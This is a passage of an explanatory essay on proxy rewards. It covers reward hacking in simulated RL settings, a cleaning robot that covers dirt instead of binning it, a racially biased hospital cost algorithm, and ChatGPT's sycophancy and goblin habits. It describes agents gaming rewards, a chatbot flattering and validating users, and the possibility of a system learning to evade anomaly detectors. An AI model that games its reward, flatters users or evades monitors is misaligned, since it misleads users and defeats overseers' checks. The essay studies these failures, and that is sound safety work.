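Pan and colleagues tested nine proxies in four simulated settings. Besides the merge, the traffic setting included a bottleneck where a highway narrows from four lanes to two and then to one. In the COVID-19 setting, a network sets social distancing rules for a population modelled on Austin, Texas. Each day it receives test results, but not the true number of infections, and can tighten, relax or keep the rules. In the diabetes setting, a network chooses an insulin dose every five minutes. The fourth setting is *Riverraid*, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and shoots enemies.

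The researchers sorted the proxies into three classes. A misweighted proxy includes everything in the true reward but weights the parts wrongly. A different-concept proxy, which the paper calls "ontological", replaces the goal with another quantity, such as speed instead of journey time. A restricted-scope proxy measures only part of the system. For example, a city that monitored only its highways might push congestion onto local streets.

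| Setting | Class | Proxy | Did true reward fall in larger networks? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | Misweighting | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Misweighting | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Different concept | Speed instead of journey time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Restricted scope | Speed near the merge only | Yes, suddenly |
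| COVID-19 | Misweighting | Too little weight on health | No |
| COVID-19 | Different concept | No political cost | Yes, suddenly |
| *Riverraid* | Misweighting | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| *Riverraid* | Different concept | Survival with a penalty for shooting | No |
| Diabetes | Different concept | Health risk instead of cost | Yes, gradually |

The classes overlap. Measuring speed near the merge changes both the quantity measured and the area where it is measured, and leaving out political cost amounts to giving it a weight of zero.

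The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the setting. At the sudden shifts, which Pan and colleagues call phase transitions, the proxy reward jumped as the true reward dropped. A developer who saw only the proxy would probably have mistaken the jump for a breakthrough. The researchers conclude that extrapolating trends from less capable systems isn't enough to ensure safety.

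The larger networks found a different policy under the same reward, so this shift differs from the abrupt changes in the best policy that small changes in a reward can cause. A merging car either joins the highway or doesn't, which leaves little room for gradual change. Insulin doses can rise in small steps, which may be why the diabetes proxy caused harm gradually.

Network size is only one measure of capability, so the researchers tried three others:

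- **Training time.** In *Riverraid*, with too little weight on smooth movement, both rewards rose at first. With further training the proxy kept rising and the true reward fell.
- **Precision of actions.** In traffic, they rounded the network's chosen acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. Finer steps left the proxy reward roughly unchanged but lowered the true reward.
- **Quality of observations.** In the COVID-19 setting, more random testing gave the network better information. The proxy reward showed no clear change, and the true reward fell slightly.

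These checks support the general pattern, though each covers only one setting.

### Why four proxies did no harm

Three of the four harmless proxies were misweighted. A wrong weight matters only if some available policy trades one goal for another at a rate between the right weight and the wrong one. Suppose the true reward subtracts one point per second of journey time and one per unit of acceleration, while the proxy subtracts only half a point per unit of acceleration. A policy that saves 3 seconds but adds 4 units of acceleration gains a point under the proxy and loses a point under the true reward. If it saved 5 seconds, it would gain points under both rewards, and if it saved only 1 second, it would lose points under both. All three versions of the policy would gain points under a proxy that left out acceleration.

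The counts fit this explanation, since one of the four misweighted proxies did harm, compared with three of the four different-concept proxies. But the counts are very small, and the lane-change proxy shows that a reward can include every goal and still fail badly.

The other harmless proxy looks much less promising. It rewarded the plane in *Riverraid* for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game score. Larger networks shot less but steered better, so they survived longer, which raised the proxy reward and also let them earn points by passing more checkpoints.

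The correlation between proxy and true reward explains part of the difference. For a given network, Pan and colleagues took one version from the first 1 percent of training and another with the highest proxy reward. They ran each version 30 times and correlated the two rewards across the runs. Proxies that were highly correlated with the true reward showed no reward hacking. The speed proxy in the merge was the only one tested with a negative correlation, and it showed the most reward hacking. Between these extremes, correlation did not reliably predict reward hacking, because true reward also fell for some proxies with a clear positive correlation. Training lowered the correlations, but they generally stayed high.

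Some of these proxies were also not entirely harmless. The one for smooth movement in *Riverraid* did no harm as networks grew, but it lowered the true reward after longer training. Some of the planes rewarded for not shooting exploited a bug that held them still at the start of the level, where they could survive without firing. The researchers later labelled a set of policies by hand and counted seven of the ten trained on a misweighted reward in the merge as problematic, although the labels only compare policies with one another. That reward appears to be the one with too small a penalty for acceleration.

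Theory gives a reason to expect such exceptions. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) uses a strict standard from a 2022 paper by Skalse and colleagues, under which a proxy is "unhackable" if raising its expected total can never lower the expected true total. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems about this standard. If a system can adjust its policy freely in every direction, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or rate them all the same. If the system can choose only from a finite list of policies, then under a mild condition some imperfect but useful proxy is unhackable.

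The four proxies were probably harmless because the networks never reached the policies on which the proxy and the true reward seriously disagreed. The proxies probably don't meet the strict standard over all possible policies. Wahi makes the same point about optimisation in general, where the damage depends on whether the optimiser can reach policies on which the proxy is wrong. A proxy that is harmless with one network can therefore cause damage with a better one.

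### Detecting the bad policies

In real traffic or a real epidemic, people may not be able to measure the true reward in time, so Pan and colleagues tested whether a program could flag bad policies without it. For comparison, they gave the program a trusted policy from a small or medium-sized network whose behaviour a person had judged acceptable. In the merge task with the speed proxy, that network had one hidden layer of four units.

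One of the researchers labelled 74 policies from five traffic and COVID-19 tasks, marking 38 as problematic. At regular points in a run, the detector compared the actions the two policies would probably take in the situation the suspect policy had reached. It then calculated an anomaly score from either the average or the range of the differences over the run.

The main measure was the chance that a random problematic policy got a higher anomaly score than a random acceptable one. Guessing would give 50 percent. In the merging task with the speed proxy, two detectors that averaged the differences reached 52.7 and 55.4 percent, while one that used the range reached 71.4 percent. In the COVID-19 task, the averaging detectors reached 45.2 and 59.5 percent and the range detector 88.1 percent. On the other three tasks, the averaging detectors did better, at 75 to 89 percent.

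Each detector thus performed close to chance on at least one task. To pick the right detector, a developer would need examples of the failure it is supposed to find. Distance from a trusted policy is also an imperfect sign of trouble, because a much better policy would differ from it too. The researchers add that a system trained to avoid being flagged could learn to exploit the detector's weaknesses, as it does with any other proxy.

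### Staying close to ordinary driving

Laidlaw and colleagues used the merge to explain why a sensible designer would reward speed. Higher average speed went with shorter journeys under a base policy that imitated human drivers. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so data from ordinary traffic would not reveal the problem. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation because they compared whole runs of their own networks.

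Laidlaw and colleagues say that reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on a correlated proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In the merge task, the policy trained on speed alone meets this criterion. It scored −57,380 on the true reward, compared with −2,280 for the base policy and −930 for a policy trained on the true reward.

Their remedy is a penalty for reaching situations that the base policy rarely reaches. If *r* is the correlation between the rewards under the base policy, they prove that

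true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × [proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)].

Both gains are measured in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under the base policy. The divergence χ² measures how much more often the new policy's typical situations and actions occur under the new policy than under the base policy. It is 0 if the two policies behave identically and 1 if, on average, these situations and actions occur twice as often under the new policy. The result doesn't apply if the new policy does things that the base policy never does.

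Suppose *r* is 0.8 and the proxy rises by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4, the formula guarantees only that the true reward won't fall by more than a quarter of a standard deviation.

Staying near ordinary behaviour avoids disasters but can rule out large improvements. With the best penalty, the true reward in the merge rose to −1,150, which closed about 84 percent of the gap between the base policy and the policy trained on the true reward. In the COVID-19 setting, the best penalty closed only about 21 percent of the corresponding gap.

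The penalty's weight also had a threshold. At 0.00001, the median score over five runs of the merge was −54,350. Doubling the weight to 0.00002 raised the median to −1,350, but the results varied so widely that the ramp was probably still blocked in some runs. At 0.00004 the score was −1,150 with little variation, and at 0.0002 it fell to −1,850.

A penalty on differences in actions, like the KL penalty used for language models, worked almost as well in the merge, but it barely improved on the base policy, if at all, in the diabetes and COVID-19 settings. Laidlaw and colleagues use insulin to show why. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks almost normal, but the small differences add up to dangerous glucose levels. The same problem may have weakened the earlier detectors, which also compared actions. For a chatbot that gives a single response to a prompt, penalties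 on actions and on situations are equivalent.

Liu and colleagues point out that Laidlaw and colleagues chose their best settings by looking at the true reward, which a real developer wouldn't have. Liu and colleagues instead assume a correlation and train the policy against the worst reward consistent with it. Their policies did better in the worst case and stayed competitive on the true reward. But someone still has to choose the correlation, and they know of no principled way to do it. They searched over values and chose 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for diabetes.

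### A robot that hides dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) uses a setting small enough to account for the whole gap between proxy and true reward. A robot moves around a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin or cover the dirt with a rug. The proxy reward comes from a sensor that counts the squares that don't look dirty, while the true reward counts deliveries to the bin.

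Before training anything, Osei compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One always covered dirt, and the other always used the bin. Their average sensor readings were nearly the same, at 24.0 and 23.9, but the first made no deliveries and the second averaged 3.6. An agent then trained on the sensor reading reached 23 without delivering anything.

Osei's remedy subtracts 2 points each time the robot covers dirt, and 2 more if it is still carrying dirt at the end. Every patch the robot deals with ends up in the bin, under a rug or still in its hands, so the sensor's gain equals the number of deliveries plus the number of penalised events. The new agent also reached 23 on the sensor, but it covered nothing and made two deliveries. Osei says it abandoned no dirt, but the paper reports that it picked up three patches and delivered only two.

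The penalty worked because Osei already knew both ways of cheating, but it wasn't enough by itself. Half of each training batch also came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, newer data gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent drifted back towards making no deliveries. All the training used one fixed layout, so the agent might do worse in a different room.

### The value of a known true reward

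A simulation with a known true reward can show that the proxy caused the harm. In the merge, the same kind of network did well when trained on the true reward, so the road and the learning method did not cause the harm. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) uses the same kind of comparison in small grids and simulated robots with planted false rewards. In one grid, pressing a certain square earns 5 points that don't count towards the true reward, and the highest-scoring behaviour is to press it repeatedly while pushing a box the wrong way.

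Such experiments can't show how often ordinary rewards fail, because the researchers choose the flaws. Pan and colleagues built the nine proxies they tested, so the five that failed don't give a failure rate for ordinary rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues went further and tuned their training settings so that reward hacking would occur when no penalty was applied, which is reasonable for testing a remedy but useless for estimating a rate. The networks that steered the cars were also tiny compared with modern language models, so the sizes at which their behaviour changed don't indicate the size at which a chatbot's might.

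Researchers also choose what counts as the true reward. In the diabetes setting, Pan and colleagues took the point of view of a patient who can't afford the safest treatment. Their true reward was expected cost, with insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, and their proxy was health risk. Larger networks reduced the risk but used so much insulin that treatment cost more overall. Laidlaw and colleagues instead used health risk as the true reward and expected cost as the proxy, so a policy that failed in one study could count as a success in the other. A similar objection applies to the COVID-19 result. The larger networks imposed restrictions early and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This counted as a failure only because the true reward included a political penalty for acting before the public could see an outbreak.

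Even a stipulated true reward is hard to obtain for language models. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained a chatbot, they used a large reward model as a stand-in for the true reward, as in Gao's experiments. They left out the usual comparison with a system trained directly on the true reward because they found that, with enough optimisation, the chatbot could exploit the large model too.

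## Hospital care: predicting cost instead of illness

Hospitals have no exact measure of how much care each patient needs, whereas a researcher who builds a traffic simulation can specify the true reward. Many US hospitals and insurers estimate need with commercial algorithms. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one of the most widely used of these, which predicted how much a patient's care would cost in the coming year. Hospitals treated the prediction as a measure of need.

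The hospital in the audit used the scores to choose patients for a care management programme, which gives people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more primary care appointments. It automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile for enrolment. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent background information to their doctors and asked the doctors to consider enrolling them.

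### Why the developer chose cost

Ideally, a hospital would pick the patients who would gain most from the programme, but it is hard to estimate how each patient would fare with and without it. Health systems simplify the problem by assuming that the people with the greatest needs gain the most. The developer chose total medical spending in the coming year as the label to represent need. The inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race.

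Cost was a reasonable thing to predict. Insurers already record it, whereas health has no single measure. Sicker people usually need more expensive care, and one purpose of the programme is to save money. The industry also usually judged algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost, as the Society of Actuaries did when it compared ten widely used ones. Cost is a different-concept proxy for health, in the terms of the traffic experiments.

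But spending depends on the care people receive as well as the care they need. Everyone in the audit had insurance, yet insured patients may still lack transport, childcare or time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also cite evidence that Black patients trust the health system less and that doctors perceive them differently. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor.

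Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients costs $1,801 a year less on average than care for White patients. Suppose a White patient and a Black patient each have four chronic illnesses, and the White patient's care will cost $12,000 and the Black patient's $10,199. A perfect predictor of cost would rank the White patient as needier. Leaving race out of the inputs doesn't prevent this, because the difference is in the label, which is the cost the system is trained to predict.

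### The gap in illness at equal scores

Obermeyer and colleagues had access to the algorithm's inputs, scores and label, which outside researchers rarely get for a commercial product. They also had medical records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients. They compared Black and White patients with the same score by how sick they were and how much their care cost.

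At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse laboratory results and vital signs than White patients with the same score. For example, their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. The researchers calculated from earlier studies that these differences imply 7.6 and 30 percent higher mortality, respectively.

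Black and White patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5 percent of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked the predictions against actual costs would therefore have found almost nothing wrong.

Counting how many Black patients the algorithm selected would not have revealed the problem either. Black patients made up 17.7 percent of those above the automatic threshold but only 11.9 percent of the whole sample, so the algorithm could even have appeared to favour them. But Black patients were much sicker, with an average of 1.90 active conditions compared with 1.20 for White patients.

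To estimate how many Black patients the algorithm had passed over, the researchers simulated a selection with no racial gap in illness at the threshold. They compared the White patient just above the threshold with the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the two patients at the threshold were equally ill. The swaps raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

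That number is more useful as a measure of the gap than as a forecast of what a corrected algorithm would do. The swaps used patients' actual illnesses in the year the algorithm was trying to predict, which no algorithm could know in advance. They also went in only one direction, so a very sick White patient below the threshold never moved up.

### Three labels, the same data

The researchers then trained three new models in the same way on a random two-thirds of the data, without race as an input. Only the label differed:

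- **Total cost** was all medical spending in the coming year.
- **Avoidable cost** was spending on emergency visits and hospital stays.
- **Chronic conditions** was the number of conditions that flared up during the year.

They tested the models on the remaining third. For each model, they took the patients at or above the 97th percentile of predicted risk and calculated those patients' share of all costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions.

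| Label used in training | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the selected group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model trained on chronic conditions found 41 percent more of those conditions than the cost model did, so Obermeyer and colleagues slightly understate the differences when they describe the models' accuracy as notably similar. The make-up of the selected group varied more than any accuracy figure, with the share of Black patients nearly doubling from one model to another.

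The avoidable-costs column shows most clearly how an overall figure can hide this. The cost model scored 18.7 percent and the chronic-conditions model 18.2 percent, close enough that a developer might think either would do. But the group selected by the cost model was 14.1 percent Black, compared with 26.7 percent for the chronic-conditions model.

This can happen because an accuracy figure combines results across patients, regardless of who they are. Among 1,000 patients, the top 3 percent is 30 people. If 14.1 percent of them are Black, that is about four people, and if 26.7 percent are, it is about eight. Replacing four White patients with four Black patients who have similar avoidable costs would hardly change the group's total avoidable costs.

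Each model did best on the outcome it was trained to predict, so a developer who compares models by how accurately they predict cost will tend to choose one trained on cost. Collecting data on more patients or using a better learning method would not reveal the mistake, because the test and the training label both use cost as a substitute for illness.

### How much the doctors corrected

The algorithm did not make the final decision for most patients, so doctors could in principle have corrected its errors. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores, at the same rates, the figure would have been 18.3 percent. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised it to 26.9 percent.

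Doctors therefore corrected very little of the bias. The simulations suggest that a hospital shouldn't rely on a human check to make up for a poor label, especially when the score also determines which patients the doctor reviews. They don't show that the doctors judged badly, because they leave out some practical reasons why a patient might not enrol.

### Equal scores with the same label

The hospital algorithm's main fault was its label, so a second model trained on the same label would probably have had the same fault. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) examines a different problem, underspecification, which can arise even when the label is sound. Training can produce many models that score equally well on a standard test, and nothing in the specification determines which one the developer gets.

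Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person passes on the disease at a rate β per day and stays infectious for *D* days on average. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, and only that difference can be estimated from the early data. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 and *D* is 10, but also if β is 0.7 and *D* is 2. The two versions fit the early data equally well, but about 30 percent of the population is infected at the peak in the first and about 4.5 percent in the second. The version a developer gets can depend on the values the fitting procedure happened to start from.

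Neural networks also start from random values. A number called the random seed determines these values and other random choices in training. D'Amour and colleagues trained sets of models that in most cases differed only in their seeds. They checked that the models scored about equally on ordinary test data, then gave them stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour.

In one set of 50 image classifiers, accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, it averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the ordinary photographs gave little indication of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

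The researchers found similar differences in models closer to use in hospitals. They trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease, varying only the random starting values in fine-tuning. Their accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. That comparison used only 287 images from the new camera. The evidence from a model of skin conditions was even weaker, since chance could explain most of the variation between skin types.

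Another experiment used records from 703,782 patients to predict acute kidney injury. The researchers trained 15 models, using five random seeds for each of three network designs, and the models scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on the main measure of accuracy. The researchers then altered the test records by shifting the time of day and removing blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. Accuracy fell, much further for some models than for others. The changes reversed many decisions in two models that differed only in their seeds, but the reversed decisions were mostly for different patients or at different times in each model.

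The models had evidently learned about hospital routine as well as kidneys. Staff order extra tests for patients who worry them, so the timing of a test is a useful clue until the hospital changes its schedule. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time stamps was equally accurate on the standard test. By contrast, training the hospital model to predict chronic conditions instead of cost made it worse at finding expensive patients.

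Language models varied in a similar way. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a system that works out which person a pronoun refers to, all with an accuracy between 96.0 and 96.5 percent. They measured how closely each version's choices followed the actual share of women in different occupations. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and was almost unrelated to accuracy. These systems used BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, so the size of the effect may be quite different in current models.

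D'Amour and colleagues conclude that the results of a stress test apply only to the trained model that was tested, not to its design or training method. An audit of a hospital algorithm may therefore not apply to the next version, even if the developer changes only the random seed.

### The developer's response and later audits

After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the developer, which a news report in the AI Incident Database identifies as Optum. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identifies the product as Impact Pro, with an estimated reach of 100 million Americans. Optum repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and got the same result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores.

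The researchers and the company then kept the inputs and training method but replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions. This result comes from a trial, though it is often quoted as if the company had fixed the product. The researchers wrote only that they hoped to include improvements in a future version.

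Optum thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading". The criticism holds because hospitals were using the score to decide who needed help, though Optum had a point in that the algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups, as designed. New York's financial regulator told Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, to show that the algorithm was not racially biased or stop using it, according to Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*.

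Obermeyer told Scientific American (*Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*) that he hoped developers would run basic audits before a product reached patients. Such an audit has to compare the predictions with something other than the training label. Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (2021) that bias from a badly measured proxy is harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias.

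Progress on routine audits has been slow. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) reports that the field has no agreed quantitative method for checking whether algorithms in use produce biased results. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* (2026) explains that standard fairness measures are hard to apply in medicine because patient populations and the consequences of errors differ between settings. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (2026), a systematic review, notes that people using biased algorithms often don't know about the bias.

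*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure for finding problems in the data before anyone builds a product. The measure is based on learning curves, which track how a model's performance changes as it receives more training data.

Adding inputs can also make a risk score worse when the label is a proxy. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that a developer should leave out an input if, after accounting for the other inputs, it is related to the proxy and the true outcome in opposite directions. Suppose that people who live far from a hospital are slightly sicker than their other records suggest but spend less because they seldom go. Adding distance would improve predictions of cost but make the score a worse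 guide to illness.

### Objections to changing the label

A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, with some of the same weaknesses as cost. A condition enters the records only if someone diagnoses it. Black patients in the audit made fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.31 a year compared with 4.94), so their records may leave out more illness. If so, a model trained on those records would still underestimate their needs, and the audit may have understated the gap.

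A simple count of conditions also gives a mild condition the same weight as a severe one. An index that combines health and cost avoids relying on either alone, but someone has to decide how much weight to give each. Unless the developer publishes those weights, this is another hidden trade-off.

Even a better measure of illness does not identify the patients the programme would help most. Some very sick people may gain little from an extra nurse, while others with fewer illnesses might avoid a hospital stay with that help. Obermeyer and colleagues report that such programmes mainly prevent medical crises and don't reduce overall spending, so avoidable cost may be closer to the programme's purpose. But avoidable cost still depends on who seeks care and where.

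A more basic objection is that changing the label doesn't make access to care more equal. In a 2020 commentary reprinted by Stoyanovich and Wood in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Kusner and Loftus warn that an algorithmic solution can sometimes "paper over a system that needs fundamental change". They recommend modelling how inequality affects the data. This requires knowledge from outside the dataset, because different causes can produce identical records.

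These objections are good reasons to keep testing a new label, but they don't justify keeping the old one. The trial index removed most of the measured gap with the same inputs and training method. A hospital can also adopt a better label while it works to improve access to care.

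## ChatGPT: small reward signals that changed its manner

The hospital algorithm learned from a single label, so replacing the label changed its whole objective. OpenAI trains ChatGPT on many reward signals, and in two episodes a few of them changed how the chatbot talked. In April 2025 an update made it flatter its users. From late 2025 its newer models mentioned goblins more and more often.

### The GPT-4o update

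GPT-4o was one of the models behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI updated the model's personality and helpfulness every few months. Engineers tested many small adjustments separately, combined them into one model, and then evaluated that model for launch.

The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people sometimes give a response a thumbs-up because it agrees with them.

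OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check" (sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear). The company doesn't explain what the primary signal measured, or whether engineers reduced its weight or added other signals that outweighed it.

Changes that look harmless separately can do this together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a frank reply 0.05 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes gives the flattering reply an advantage of 0.02. The frank reply still leads by 0.03 after one change and by 0.01 after two, but after all three the flattering reply leads by 0.01. An engineer who tested each change separately would have found nothing wrong, which fits OpenAI's report that each change had looked beneficial individually.

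The updated model did more than flatter. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

### Why the update passed its tests

OpenAI's review began with offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared sets of prompts. The results for mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published principles discouraged it and its staff had discussed the risk for some time.

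The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users. Its A/B tests compare thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. These users seemed to like the new version.

That result was weak evidence because the update had trained the model to earn the same kind of ratings. The industry's tests of hospital algorithms had a similar flaw, since they checked predictions of cost against actual cost. An A/B test can show that users like a model, but not whether they like it for a good reason. People also tend to rate a response before they know whether its advice works. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

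Expert testers on the staff also talked to the model. Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but by OpenAI's account their testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. The company chose the favourable numbers over these impressions and released the update because trial users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

A New York Times investigation gave a less flattering account of the same decision. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a version called HH did best in A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic, but management approved it anyway.

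In both accounts, staff had doubts, but user data outweighed them. The accounts differ on whether anyone had identified the problem. If the testers felt only vaguely uneasy, a test for sycophancy might have stopped the launch, but if managers overruled testers who had named the problem, they could have overruled a test result too.

OpenAI released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear the model was misbehaving. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

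OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and hadn't announced it in advance. Afterwards, it concluded that no launch is really small. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems with personality, reliability or deception block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try models early.

### The goblins

The second change was mostly harmless, and OpenAI investigated it more thoroughly. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) begins in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. The company looked for verbal habits that might explain this. A safety researcher had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few responses and asked colleagues to include them in the search. Since the launch, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent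 and its use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, and it was not especially alarmed by the increases at the time.

With GPT-5.4, a few months later, the creatures became even more common, and this time OpenAI found that most of them appeared in responses that used Nerdy, one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy's system prompt asked for playful language and enthusiasm for science. It accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, so responses with Nerdy mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as responses without it.

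Something other than a reward could have caused this concentration. The system prompt encouraged whimsy, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may ask more questions about fantasy games. OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses from RL training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't. In 76.2 percent of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for the responses with those words.

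The responses being compared answered the same task, so the subject of the question can't explain the difference in reward. But a response with a goblin in it was probably more playful in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove that the word itself earned the extra reward. OpenAI doesn't report how large the advantage was.

The Nerdy reward applied only to training with the Nerdy prompt, but the model also mentioned goblins without that prompt. OpenAI tracked these mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, if mentions doubled from 4 to 8 percent of Nerdy responses, they might also have doubled from 0.05 to 0.1 percent of other responses. The habit could therefore spread to every kind of conversation while remaining far more common in Nerdy ones.

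OpenAI also describes how later training can reinforce such a habit. RL rewards playful responses, some of which mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often. Developers then use some of the model's responses as fine-tuning examples, and the model learns to copy the goblins in them even without a reward. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal habits of the model, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

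OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking's mentions of goblins and gremlins fell. The company also removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although it never had a Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

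*The goblins are the paperclips*, a forum post about OpenAI's account, points out that people noticed this habit because it involved a single noun, which is easy to search for. A reward that made a model slightly overconfident, or changed how often it used a tool, would be much harder to spot. The post suggests that rewards may affect behaviour outside their intended setting far more often than people notice. That is plausible, but there is no way to count the unnoticed cases.

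### How a minor reward can decide the outcome

A reward with little weight can still determine a model's manner, because many responses are equally good in every other respect. Suppose that training combines four scores, each between 0 and 1, and that three responses to a question receive these invented scores:

| Reward | Weight | Correct and plain | Correct, with a goblin | Wrong, with a goblin |
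| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Safety | 0.15 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Playful style | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Weighted total | | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.25 |

Style has only 5 percent of the weight, but it determines which of the two correct responses scores higher because their other scores are equal. This is a near-tie, like the two actions worth 1.00 and 0.99. Style can't raise the wrong response above a correct one, since it adds at most 0.05 and a correct answer adds 0.50. Tests of correctness, helpfulness and safety would therefore give the same results whether or not the model mentioned goblins throughout its answers.

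A reward difference of 0.01 can affect training because many RL methods compare several responses to the same prompt, so whatever the responses have in common cancels out. GRPO, a widely used method, also divides each response's difference from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With rewards of 0.92 and 0.93, the average is 0.925 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the adjusted rewards are −1 and +1. If style counted for ten times as much, the gap would be 0.1, but the adjusted rewards would still be −1 and +1. So when responses tie on everything else, reducing the weight of the deciding reward doesn't change the adjusted rewards under GRPO. OpenAI doesn't specify in either account how it adjusts its rewards.

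Flattery probably needed more reinforcement than the goblins did, because the primary reward signal had been discouraging it. But many conversations have no correct answer to check, such as when someone asks for an opinion of a poem. A score for correctness then hardly separates an honest reply from a gushing one, so the user's approval counts for more than its weight in the reward suggests. Public rankings based on users' votes can also encourage a model to flatter.

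### A controlled test of the spread

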